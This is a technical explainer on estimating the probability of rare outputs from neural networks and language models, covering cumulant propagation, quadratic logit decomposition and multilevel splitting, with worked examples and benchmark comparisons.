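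The proof of this factor-n advantage assumes polynomial activation functions and a fixed depth, and it concerns the average over random weights as n grows. It also requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. At any particular width, the advantage also depends on the constants. At width 256, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at K = 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the code often ran slower than sampling because nobody had optimised it for the hardware.

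### The rare-event test

A small squared error can still be too large for estimating the probability of a rare event. With n = 256 and K = 3, 1/nᴷ is 6 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a typical error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ before any constant factor. That error is about 24,000 times a probability of 10⁻⁸. The theorems also do not cover the step function that turns a number into a yes or no. The support for using cumulants on rare events therefore comes from an experiment.

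Wu and colleagues took random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input z exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that z > 3. This probability depends on the random weights, so they sorted the 205 random seeds by probability into seven groups, each spanning a factor of ten. They compared the factorised method with K = 3 to N = 5,695 runs of naive sampling, which take a similar amount of arithmetic.

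Here 1/N is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30%. The 1/√(Np) formula gives a relative error of about 1,000% for naive sampling, which would need about 6 million runs to reach 30%. Cumulant propagation outperformed all the baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below 1/N, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Outperforming the other methods means little at the lower end of that range, because at small enough probabilities none of the methods did much better than always estimating zero. Doing so gives a relative error of exactly 100%, since this test divides a group's root mean squared error by its root mean squared probability. Estimates that were all 1,000 times too low would score 99.9%, although the Itakura–Saito loss would penalise them very heavily.

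Two baselines help separate the effect of the third-order terms. One, a close relative of GLD, estimates the mean and variance of z from sample runs and reports the normal tail above 3. Taking the mean and variance from cumulant propagation instead gave similar results, so most of this baseline's error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. The other also estimates the third cumulant from the samples, then uses a Hermite expansion to pass all three cumulants through the step function. For probabilities below 1/N, it did better than the normal tail and worse than full cumulant propagation.

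The third cumulant helps, and Wu and colleagues estimated it more accurately from the weights than from the samples. A rough calculation suggests this is because the sampling noise is about as large as the cumulant itself. After rescaling to variance 1, the third cumulant of 5,695 samples from a normal distribution typically differs from the true value of zero by √(6/5,695), or about 0.03. If a neuron with random weights added up 256 independent ReLU outputs, its true third cumulant would typically be about 0.025.

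### Training on the calculated estimate

The estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can work on it directly. Wu and colleagues tried this in what they call mechanistic distillation, where a small "student" network learns to copy a random "teacher" without either network running on any input. The teacher had width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers. For each pair of outputs A and B, the loss is

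E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

so K = 2 is enough. To get the covariance between the two networks, they treated them as halves of one larger network that both receive the same input.

For comparison, they trained the same student by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with 36 sampled inputs per step to match the compute. Both students learned over 256 steps, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. One possible reason is that the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins. Another is that errors in the calculated loss can push in the same direction at every step, whereas sampling errors are independent and tend to cancel out.

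Their larger hope is to reduce the risk of dangerous outputs so rare that ordinary training never samples them. A calculated loss could still account for these outputs, so training on it could make them less likely. The distillation experiment did not test this because it involved no rare event.

### A network that computes the same thing twice

Structure that defeats layer-by-layer modelling rarely arises from random weights, but it is easy to build by hand. The Alignment Research Center gives an example due to Thomas Read. Let h be a pseudorandom function that equals 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no pattern that a simple model could detect. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, h(x)). The second layer computes h(x) again from x and outputs 1 if the result equals the stored value.

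This network always outputs 1. After the first layer, a layer-by-layer model has a distribution for x and represents the stored value as a fair coin flip, without recording that x determines it. At the second layer, it treats the recomputed h(x) as another independent coin flip. Two fair coin flips match half the time, so the estimate is 0.5.

A factor-of-two error would be tolerable, but such errors multiply. If the network makes this check with 30 unrelated pseudorandom functions and outputs 1 only when all of them match, the estimate is 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹, when the true probability is 1.

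Covariance propagation can fail in the same way on a small ReLU network. Let x be standard normal. The first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose difference is x and whose sum is |x|. The second layer recomputes |x| from x and subtracts the stored |x|, so the result is always zero. But x and |x| have zero covariance, and a normal model treats uncorrelated quantities as independent. Covariance propagation therefore gives the result a standard deviation of 0.82 and a probability of about 10% of exceeding 1. With K = 3 the method would at least detect some dependence, since κ(x, x, |x|) is 0.80. For a pseudorandom h, the low-order cumulants would show no dependence.

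The Center suggests noticing that both layers compute h(x) and modeling it as a single coin flip. This requires a joint model of all the layers. If that model allows combinations of activations that no input could produce, it will predict that the network's internal consistency checks sometimes fail, although they never do. If it allows only combinations that some input produces, it amounts to a distribution over inputs, so it can give a rare event a positive probability only by including an input that triggers it. When such an input is too hard to find, the model generally has to assign the event zero probability.

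The Center tentatively proposes tracking quantities such as moments without requiring that any actual distribution has them. Cumulant propagation with K above 2 already works somewhat like this and, as Wu notes, has no neat interpretation as a projection onto a simpler set of distributions.

### Trained weights, depth and real data

Training can create structure that cumulant propagation discards. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that the method starts from normal distributions and tracks the lowest-order departures from them, but that specific higher-order departures can become much more important in a trained network. This can happen even in a network with one wide hidden layer where only the second set of weights has been trained. ARC writes in *Competing with sampling* that it does not expect cumulant propagation to work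 there, because the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. ARC conjectures that calculation can match sampling on any network (the matching sampling principle). In line with this, it hopes to give the estimator extra "advice" about which terms to track and to update it with each training step, but it has not yet published an algorithm that does this for deep trained networks.

Depth is a problem even with random weights. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, while sampling error does not grow with depth. At K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 would then multiply the squared error by 512. When ARC launched a public contest in 2026 to improve its methods, it acknowledged that they "break down as the depth grows". Entrants had to estimate the mean outputs of random ReLU networks, rather than rare probabilities, within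 a fixed computing budget.

The networks in the contest's first main round had a width of 256 and, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), 32 layers, up from 8 in the warm-up. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. For the second round, the organisers increased the width to 1,024 and cut the depth to 16 layers to make cumulant methods more competitive.

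*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of entries posted on the contest forum, reports that the gain from K = 3 fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. One entrant attributed the decline to error in the means, which each layer passes on almost unchanged and adds to. The survey covers only entrants who chose to publish, which excludes the leaders.

Raising K further does not reliably fix the problem. At 32 layers, K = 4 ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* reports that higher orders improve the estimate at first but eventually make it diverge. However, ARC thinks this matters mainly for very narrow networks, with widths around 16.

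The method also needs a formula for the input distribution. Wu and colleagues list inputs known only through examples as an open problem. They cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who measured low-order cumulants from data for small classifiers of handwritten digits. But such cumulants, like GLD's mean and standard deviation, cannot reflect a rare cluster of inputs missing from the data. Language models are harder still because their inputs are discrete tokens and their layers are transformers. The Alignment Research Center listed even transformers with random weights as an open question in 2025.

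## Quadratic logit decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the final activation of each ordinary input into two parts, recombines parts from different inputs, and counts how often the combinations would produce the target token. It uses no weights except the unembedding, so it works on trained transformers, which cumulant propagation cannot yet handle.

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) grew out of an earlier attempt to model the logits as Gaussian. Hilton recalled in his talk that this failed because a Gaussian that fitted the body of the distribution did not capture the tails. The Gaussian model was still useful because it let the researchers split each activation into two parts and treat them as independent. QLD keeps this split without assuming a Gaussian distribution. ARC describes QLD as fitting a distribution of the form "the sum of two independent random variables".

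Engineers use a similar technique, separable Monte Carlo, to estimate the probability that a structure fails because its response to a load exceeds its capacity. *Improving accuracy of failure probability estimates with separable Monte Carlo* (Smarslok, Haftka and colleagues, 2010) derives accuracy estimates for the technique. The technique requires response and capacity to be statistically independent, which is often reasonable for the force of the wind and the strength of a beam. Independence is much less obvious in a language model, because both parts of an activation come from the same input.

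### From n activations to n² combinations

QLD has five steps:

1. Draw n inputs from the input distribution, run the model on each, and record the final activation v. Wu and Hilton use n = 2¹⁶ = 65,536.
2. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these activations, find a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ, and whiten each activation: u = A⁻¹(v − μ).
3. Choose a direction d, a vector of length one in the whitened space.
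4. Split each u into a·d + b, where the number a = d·u measures how far u extends along d, and b is the remainder, at right angles to d.
5. Pair every a with every b, and report the fraction of the n² vectors aᵢ·d + bⱼ for which the model would predict the target token.

Hilton illustrates the last step with a red triangle and a blue circle. If colour and shape are independent, then after seeing these two examples we should also expect blue triangles and red circles.

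Whitening removes the correlations between the coordinates and gives each a variance of one. Suppose v has two coordinates with mean zero, variances 4 and 2, and covariance 2. One suitable A has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), which gives u₁ = v₁/2 and u₂ = v₂ − v₁/2. Subtracting half of v₁ removes the part of v₂ that is linearly predictable from v₁. After whitening, a is uncorrelated with every coordinate of b, whatever direction d is. The code adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ so that A has an inverse.

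The n² combinations include the n real activations, since each a is also paired with its own b, but these are only 1/n of the total. If one of the 65,536 inputs produces the target token, naive sampling estimates the probability at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, while in QLD that input's real pair adds only 1/n², or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. QLD therefore gives almost no weight to direct evidence about which parts occur together.

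### Counting four billion pairs

65,536 samples give 4.3 billion pairs, and checking one pair requires comparing the target with 48,261 other tokens. QLD can skip most of this work because the acceptance region S, the set of activations for which the model predicts the target, is convex.

Write w_k for the unembedding weights of token k. The target t beats token k when (w_t − w_k)·(Au + μ) > 0, which has the form

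g_k·u + c_k > 0, with g_k = Aᵀ(w_t − w_k) and c_k = (w_t − w_k)·μ.

Each of these conditions holds on one side of a flat boundary, called a half-space, and S is where all the half-spaces overlap. A straight line can enter and leave a convex region only once. If we fix a remainder bⱼ and vary a, the vector a·d + bⱼ moves along a straight line, so the accepted values of a form a single interval (or there are none). Token k contributes the condition

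a·(g_k·d) > −(g_k·bⱼ + c_k).

This is a lower limit on a if g_k·d is positive and an upper limit if it is negative. The interval runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit.

The algorithm first sorts the n values of a. For each b, it computes the interval and finds its two ends in the sorted list by binary search. Each search takes about 16 halvings for a list of 65,536 values. The number of operations grows roughly as n log n instead of n².

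This example uses five made-up samples, with whitened coordinates (a, b) of (2, 0), (−0.5, 1.5), (−0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −1.5). Each coordinate has mean zero and variance one, and the two are uncorrelated. The target, "tree", has a higher logit than "cat" when a + b > 2.2 and a higher logit than "dog" when a + 2b < 4.5.

| b | Accepted interval for a | Sampled values of a inside it |
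|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.7 to 1.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.7 to 3.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 2.2 to 4.5 | None |
| −0.5 | 2.7 to 5.5 | None |
| −1.5 | 3.7 to 7.5 | None |

None of the five real samples produces "tree", so naive sampling would estimate zero. QLD accepts one of the 25 combinations, which pairs *a* from the first sample with *b* from the third, so it estimates 4%.

On the benchmark, most of the remaining work is computing the limits. Multiplying 65,536 vectors of 512 numbers by the unembedding takes about 3.2 × 10¹² operations. For QLD, Parulekar and Liu measured 3.3 × 10¹² operations and a running time of 1.3 seconds per target token, not counting the model runs that all the tokens share.

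QLD also never uses the probability of an input. ARC points out that it would therefore work unchanged on inputs whose tokens depend on one another, such as text from another language model.

### The shortest accepting vector

Wu and Hilton take d to be the direction of the shortest vector in whitened space for which the model predicts the target. The first-order reliability method also searches for this vector. Wu and Hilton chose this direction after trying others, including the target's unembedding weights mapped into whitened space and the mean of a standard normal vector conditioned on lying in S.

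Finding the shortest vector exactly is a convex optimisation problem with 512 unknowns and 48,261 constraints. Wu and Hilton approximate it by repeated projection. The search starts at the origin, picks a half-space that the current point lies outside, and moves the point straight to its boundary:

u_new = u − [(g_k·u + c_k)/‖g_k‖²]·g_k.

It repeats this until the point violates no condition. The result lies in S (or on its edge) but may not be the shortest such vector. For example, if the conditions are x ≥ 3 and x + y ≥ 5, the shortest vector is (3, 2), with length 3.61. Projecting onto x + y ≥ 5 first leads to (2.5, 2.5) and then to (3, 2.5), which has length 3.91. Projecting onto x ≥ 3 first leads to (3, 0) and then to (4, 1), which has length 4.12. Because the result depends on the order, Wu and Hilton run the search 200 times in random order and keep the shortest result.

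Parulekar and Liu found a bug in the public code for this search. A projection leaves the point exactly on a boundary, and rounding can put it slightly on the wrong side, so the code was supposed to tolerate tiny violations. Because of a sign error, it instead counted conditions that the point only just satisfied as violated. Fixing this improved QLD's results over those Wu and Hilton had published.

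### Uncorrelated parts can still be dependent

QLD gives the right answer on average only if a and b are independent. Whitening makes them uncorrelated, which guarantees independence if they are jointly normal. But Wu reports that the activations in these experiments are highly non-Gaussian, especially for input distributions with few possible values. So a and b can still be dependent, which can bias the estimate up or down.

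As a simple test, suppose there are two whitened coordinates, x and y, and the model predicts the target when both exceed 4. If d points along x, then a = x and b = y. With unlimited samples, QLD's estimate is Pr(x > 4) × Pr(y > 4).

Suppose first that x and y are independent standard normals multiplied by a shared scale factor s, which is 2 for one input in 100 and 0.985 for the rest. Their variances are 1, and their correlation is zero because the sign of y is independent of x. However, x and y tend to be large on the same inputs. In the rare group, each exceeds 4 with probability Φ(−2) = 0.0228, so the true probability that both do is about 0.01 × 0.0228² = 5.2 × 10⁻⁶. Over all inputs, each exceeds 4 with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and QLD multiplies these probabilities to get 6.3 × 10⁻⁸. This estimate is 82 times too low because the multiplication in effect counts the 0.01 chance of being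 in the rare group twice.

Suppose instead that, for each input, a coin flip decides which of x and y is normal with variance 2, and the other is zero. The variances are again 1 and the correlation is again zero. The two coordinates can never both exceed 4, so the true probability is zero, but the QLD estimate is (½ × Φ(−4/√2))² = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

These results depend on the direction d. The shortest accepting vector here is (4, 4), so Wu and Hilton's rule would pick the diagonal rather than the x axis. Then a = (x + y)/√2, b has length |b| = |x − y|/√2, and the model predicts the target when a > 5.66 + |b|.

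| Dependence | True probability | QLD with d along x | QLD with d along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scale factor | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mutual exclusion | 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

With the diagonal direction, the shared scale factor makes QLD's estimate 1.8 times too high instead of 82 times too low. A large a now helps most when b is small. On real inputs from the rare group, a large a usually comes with a large b, which lets another token have the highest logit. QLD combines the same a with ordinary, smaller remainders from other inputs, and more of those combinations produce the target token.

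Other acceptance regions can behave similarly. When d points to the nearest accepting vector, the lower limit on a is smallest at b = 0, and stretching b never reduces it. Stretching b can raise the upper limit, but this matters little if few values of a reach it. In that case, a shared scale factor will tend to raise QLD's estimates. This would be consistent with the overestimation that Parulekar and Liu observed on the benchmark, but so would mutual exclusion.

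There is a little direct evidence of a shared scale factor. Parulekar and Liu's own method also needs a distribution for the whitened activations, and they compared two heavy-tailed choices. One treats the coordinates as independent. The other is a multivariate Student-t distribution, which is a normal vector multiplied by a single random scale, much like the example above. On the hex inputs, the independent version gave an estimate at least 1,000 times too low for one of the 12 target tokens, and the shared-scale version for none. There was no difference on the other two input distributions, where they also tested only 12 tokens each.

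Layer normalisation also creates some dependence, because it fixes the length of the vector that the unembedding multiplies, so a large component in one direction leaves less for the others. This effect is probably minor. If the vectors were spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, and a and b contributed equally to the event, QLD would overestimate a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷ by only about 15%.

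### How the rarity divides between the parts

Even when the two parts are independent, recombining them helps only if both contribute to making the event rare. Wu and Hilton compare three ways of dividing the contribution between the parts. Let a and b be independent standard normals, and let the model predict the target when w₁a + w₂b > 5, with w₁² + w₂² = 1. The weighted sum is standard normal, so the probability p is Φ(−5) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for any such weights.

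The largest of n standard normal values is roughly √(2 ln n), so the best available pair reaches about (w₁ + w₂)√(2 ln n). For a general threshold t, p is roughly e^(−t²/2). Setting the best pair equal to t and solving for n gives the number of samples at which the first hits should appear:

n ≈ p^(−1/(w₁ + w₂)²).

| Split | Event | (w₁ + w₂)² | Samples needed | At p = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
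| None | a > 5 | 1 | p⁻¹ | 3.5 million |
| Uneven | (a + 2b)/√5 > 5 | 9/5 | p^(−5/9) | 4,300 |
| Even | (a + b)/√2 > 5 | 2 | p^(−1/2) | 1,900 |

With no split, b is irrelevant and QLD is equivalent to naive sampling. An even split gives QLD the full quadratic gain, and the uneven split appears nearly as good.

An accurate estimate takes more samples than a first hit, because one unusually high a or b can account for most of the hits. Based on the variance of the estimate, a relative error of 10% takes about 2 million samples with the even split, 29 million with the uneven one and 350 million with naive sampling. The even split therefore needs about 170 times fewer samples than naive sampling, and the uneven split about 12 times fewer. At the benchmark's 65,536 samples, the even split would give a relative error of about 55%.

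In each of the three cases, the acceptance region is a single half-space, so the shortest accepting vector is perpendicular to its boundary. The rule for choosing d selects this vector, which would make acceptance depend only on a and every row of the table the same as the first.

The rule can work when several rival tokens matter at once. Let β be the length of the shortest accepting vector. Because S is convex, every accepting vector has a component of at least β along d, so QLD returns zero unless some sampled a reaches β. In the earlier example, where eight independent standard normals must all exceed 1.28, p is 10⁻⁸ and β is 3.62. About one sample in 7,000 has an a that large, so nine or ten of 65,536 samples would reach β. This rate is close to one in √(1/p) = 10,000, which means a and b contribute about equally to the rarity. With a single rival and the same p, β is 5.61, and the chance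 that any of the samples reaches it is 0.07%.

QLD rarely returns zero on the benchmark. So for most of those tokens, either many rivals are close to the target at the nearest accepting point, or the activations have heavier tails along d than a normal distribution. It is unclear which matters more.

Wu mentions two variations. One cuts the activation into k parts instead of two, which gives nᵏ combinations. Three parts would give 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations from 65,536 samples, but the sorting trick would no longer make the running time nearly linear, and the estimate would require more independence assumptions. The other replaces the samples of one part with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. This can give a positive estimate even when all n² combinations are far from the acceptance region, but it did worse in the experiments, as one would expect if the tails are not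 normal.

### Why more samples stop helping

If a and b are independent but split the rarity badly, the estimate is noisy, which enough samples will fix. Dependence between a and b makes the estimate converge to the wrong value. In the shared-scale example, even unlimited samples give 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ or 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 5.2 × 10⁻⁶.

Wu and Hilton found that QLD improved with more samples but plateaued at a level still worse than importance sampling. This suggests that dependence is the main problem. It also suggests that the error differs from token to token, since the correction they fit before scoring would remove an error that scaled every estimate by the same factor.

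Parulekar and Liu ran QLD five times on each of 264 target tokens, and the runs seem to agree. For a given token, the estimates typically varied by at most 0.04 powers of ten, or about 10%. Across tokens, the average error had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.8 powers of ten (a factor of 4 to 60), depending on the model and distribution.

The agreement among the five runs is weaker evidence than it looks. Wu and Hilton write, when describing the compute used in these runs, that QLD reused cached activations. If all five runs used one cache, they differed only in the random order of the projections, and we can learn little from their agreement about how much a fresh set of 65,536 activations would change the estimate. The normal example with an even split suggests that the estimate could change by half or more at a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The plateau is better evidence because Wu and Hilton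 varied the number of samples.

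## Multilevel splitting

When the two parts that QLD recombines are dependent, its estimates stay wrong however many samples it uses. Multilevel splitting avoids that assumption by writing the rare probability as a product of larger ones, each conditional on the one before. It needs a score s(x) that reaches zero exactly when the target behaviour occurs, such as the margin, and a series of rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. An input that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so

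Pr[s ≥ 0] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}].

This holds exactly for any score and any levels. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, trace the idea to the 1950s, when Kahn and Harris used it to study the transmission of particles. The hard part is sampling from the conditional distributions. The adaptive version of the method does this with a population of N samples, and picks the levels as it goes:

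1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that a chosen share of the samples reach, for example the top tenth. If that score is above zero, use zero.
3. Record the fraction of samples at or above the level, and drop the rest.
4. Copy survivors at random until there are N samples again.
5. Move each copy by a random walk that preserves the input distribution, refusing any step that would take the score below the level.
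6. Go back to step 2 until the level is zero, then multiply the recorded fractions.

Without step 5, the population would soon consist of copies of a few inputs, and no score could exceed the best one in the first draw. For a standard normal input x, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use the move

x′ = (x + h·ξ)/√(1 + h²),

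where ξ is a fresh standard normal value and h sets the size of the step. If x is standard normal, so is x′. Starting from x = 2 with h = 0.5, the new value has mean 1.79 and standard deviation 0.45, so 87% of steps stay above a level of 1.28.

### Eight factors of one tenth

A standard normal variable exceeds 5.61 with probability 10⁻⁸. If a tenth of the samples at each stage exceed the next level, the levels are approximately 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20 and 5.61, and the estimate is a product of eight factors of 1/10.

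The estimate of each factor is the fraction of samples that reach the next level. With N independent samples, its relative variance is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × N), or 9/N. For large N, the relative variances of the eight factors add up to 72/N for the product. A relative error of 10% requires N = 7,200 samples per level, or 57,600 in total, compared with 10¹⁰ for naive sampling.

This is the ideal case, where moving a copy makes it independent of where it started. Cérou and Guyader prove that 72/N is a lower bound on the variance, which is higher when copies move slowly. The moves also require model runs. If every copy takes 1,000 steps at each level, the total is about 50 million runs, still 200 times fewer than naive sampling needs.

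Closer levels reduce the variance. At the limit, the method replaces only the lowest-scoring sample each time, and the relative variance falls to ln(1/p)/N, which is 18.4/N for p = 10⁻⁸. About 36,000 draws then give a relative error of 10%. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) prove that the estimate is right on average however many samples the method replaces at a time, and that replacing one is the most efficient choice. Their proof assumes exact sampling from each conditional distribution, which they call generally unrealistic, and using a finite random walk instead introduces some bias.

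### A score that leads to the event

Unlike importance sampling, splitting needs no proposal density and weights every sample equally. The final population is approximately a sample from the input distribution conditioned on the event, which is the ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling.

Splitting can also find several regions at once. For the event |Z| > 5, where the proposal N(5, 1) missed half the probability, the score is |Z| − 5. The initial samples fall on both sides of zero, and with a few thousand of them, both sides will normally still have survivors at the end.

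But splitting helps only if the score rises gradually as samples get closer to the event. In the earlier example, the target logit goes up only when all three pairs of tokens match, so there are no intermediate levels and splitting reduces to naive sampling.

The score can also rise among samples that contribute almost nothing to the failure probability. Take the earlier mixture in which most margins follow N(−8, 1), but one input in 10,000 comes from a cluster with mean −3 that causes nearly all the failures. With N = 2,000, there is an 82% chance that the initial samples include none from this cluster. If the random walk cannot cross between the clusters, the population then moves into the tail of the common one, and the estimate is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of the true 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. In the remaining runs, the estimate is at least five times too high. The estimate is correct on average, as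 it was for the poor importance sampler, but a single run will probably be far too low, and several runs might well all give similar wrong estimates.

### First use on neural networks

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, were the first to apply splitting to neural networks. They used it to estimate how often a small random change to an input makes a classifier fail. For images, their score was the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the original class. They avoided importance sampling because it scales poorly with the number of input dimensions.

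The clearest test used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already checked 500 properties of this network by formal proof and found that 172 could be violated. With 10,000 samples, a tenth surviving each level and 1,000 moves per copy, splitting found violations of all 172. Naive sampling with 10¹⁰ inputs missed eight of the rarest. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, and a typical naive run took about 3 minutes.

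On image classifiers with up to about 2 million parameters, the estimates matched naive sampling wherever the event was common enough to check. On the small grey digits of MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy, but the colour images of CIFAR-10, which have about four times as many input values, needed more. Contrary to the idealised theory, keeping a larger share of the samples at each level made the estimates more biased. One likely reason is that it adds levels, and imperfect moves introduce some error at each one.

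If the true probability is zero, the level never reaches zero and the algorithm runs forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is far too small for direct sampling to confirm.

Tit and colleagues' 2021 method replaces one sample at a time and only tests whether the probability is below a given limit. With a population of two, a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ and a 1% chance of wrongly passing a network, it needs at most 64 replacements. Each replacement takes around 50 moves, for a total of about 3,200 model runs. Naive sampling would need 46 billion runs without a failure for the same guarantee. However, the 1% guarantee holds only if 50 moves are enough to make the new sample independent of the old one, and two samples are far too few for a usable estimate of the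 probability.

### Why text is harder

In all these cases the inputs were continuous. A random walk over pixel values can take smaller steps if too many of its proposals fail to meet the current level, but the smallest possible change to a text is one token, which may change the margin a lot.

Choosing levels adaptively can fail when many samples have the same score, as the example of three matching pairs shows. Each token has 1,000 possible values, and this time the score is the number of pairs that match. Only 0.3% of inputs have even one match, so nearly all the samples tie at the lowest score, and there is no level that a tenth of them reach. Bréhier and colleagues rule out such ties by assuming a continuous score distribution. Fixed levels still work, but not well. The three factors are about 3 × 10⁻³, 10⁻³ and 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, so 10,000 samples at each level leave roughly 30, 10 and 3 survivors.

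Moving the copies is the bigger difficulty. Changing one token of the only matched pair breaks the match, so the step is rejected. A copy that starts with "cat, cat" keeps those tokens unless another pair matches first. This is harmless here because all matches are equally good. In a language model, some tokens would be far more useful than others at the next level, and the 30 survivors would largely determine which ones the search tries. This is less of a problem for MHIS because its random walk can pass through low-scoring inputs, although it visits them less often.

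### Splitting on activations

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu introduced Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which avoids the problem by moving activations instead of tokens. Activations are continuous, so the steps can be as small as necessary.

The method first runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and records the activation just before the final layer normalisation. Layer normalisation fixes the length of the vector, so a walk on the normalised activations would have to stay on a curved surface. The method also whitens the activations, because a few of the raw dimensions vary far more than the others and no single step size would suit them all.

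The random walk must preserve a distribution over activations, but the true distribution has no known formula. GA-AMLS uses a model of it instead, which Parulekar and Liu call the prior. The prior treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with much heavier tails than the normal. The score is the margin, which GA-AMLS computes by undoing the whitening and then applying the normalisation and the unembedding.

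Splitting starts from 2,000 of the recorded activations. At each level, every copy takes 900 Langevin steps, which have the form

u′ = u + h·∇ln π(u) + √(2h)·ξ,

where π is the density of the prior, ξ is standard normal noise and h is the step size. If the margin at u′ is below the current level, the copy stays put. Otherwise the usual Metropolis–Hastings rule decides, so that the walk preserves the prior above that level. During the first 126 steps the method adjusts h until it accepts about 57% of its proposals.

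The "gradient" in the method's name is the gradient of the prior's log density. For one coordinate it is −6u/(5 + u²). Its magnitude is 1 at u = 1 and only 0.57 at u = 10, where a standard normal's would be 10. This gradient keeps the copies near typical activations, often by moving them away from the target token, and only the rising levels push them towards it. In 2023, Tit and colleagues built a sampler for image classifiers that follows the gradient of the network's score instead. Such moves need smooth densities, so they replaced the hard levels with a penalty that gradually becomes stricter. On a linear test problem with a true probability of 10⁻¹², their sampler clearly beat those that did not use gradients. At 10⁻⁶ the advantage was smaller, and it vanished when every method had enough model runs.

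When Parulekar and Liu tuned the method on more common tokens, configurations with a Gaussian prior had a median loss 5.12 times that of matching configurations with a Student-t prior. The best plain random walk had a median loss 2.10 times that of the best Langevin version, even though it took twice as many steps.

### Errors that come from the prior

GA-AMLS computes its first factor from real activations, but otherwise estimates how often an activation drawn from the prior would produce the target token. If the prior doesn't match the distribution of real activations, the estimate can be wrong even with perfect sampling.

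Sampling error seems to be small. The idealised formula gives a relative error of about 12% for 2,000 samples and a probability of 10⁻⁸. In five repeated runs per token, the typical spread was at most 0.10 powers of ten, or 26%. But the average error varied much more between tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten. The top figure may be inflated, because three of the ten settings included tokens that the researchers picked because GA-AMLS had badly underestimated them. Taking more samples would do little to reduce errors of this size.

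The random walk also passes the usual checks. Acceptance rates stayed near 57%, even in runs whose final estimates were far too low, and in representative runs a copy's margin was no longer correlated with its earlier values after about 9 to 13 of the 900 steps. These checks would not detect a population stuck in one region, because a margin can fluctuate within a region that the copy never leaves. Still, the large effect of changing the prior suggests that the prior is the main problem.

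That evidence comes from the hex inputs. Parulekar and Liu varied the degrees of freedom, where fewer means heavier tails, and counted how many of 12 target tokens got an estimate at least 1,000 times too low:

| Prior for each coordinate | Severe underestimates on hex |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 of 12 |
| Student-t, 5 (the default) | 1 of 12 |
| Student-t, 10 | 6 of 12 |
| Gaussian | 11 of 12 |

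The choice made little difference on colon and english. The shared-scale version avoided the one failure at 5 degrees of freedom.

A simple calculation shows how much the independence assumption can matter. Take the event that an activation's component along some direction exceeds 6:

| Prior | Direction along one coordinate | Direction spread evenly over all 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
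| Independent Student-t | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | about 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Student-t with shared scale | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

When the coordinates are independent, their heavy tails mostly average out in any direction that mixes many coordinates. The estimate therefore depends on how the target's direction lines up with the coordinate axes. These axes are partly arbitrary, because whitening determines them only up to a rotation.

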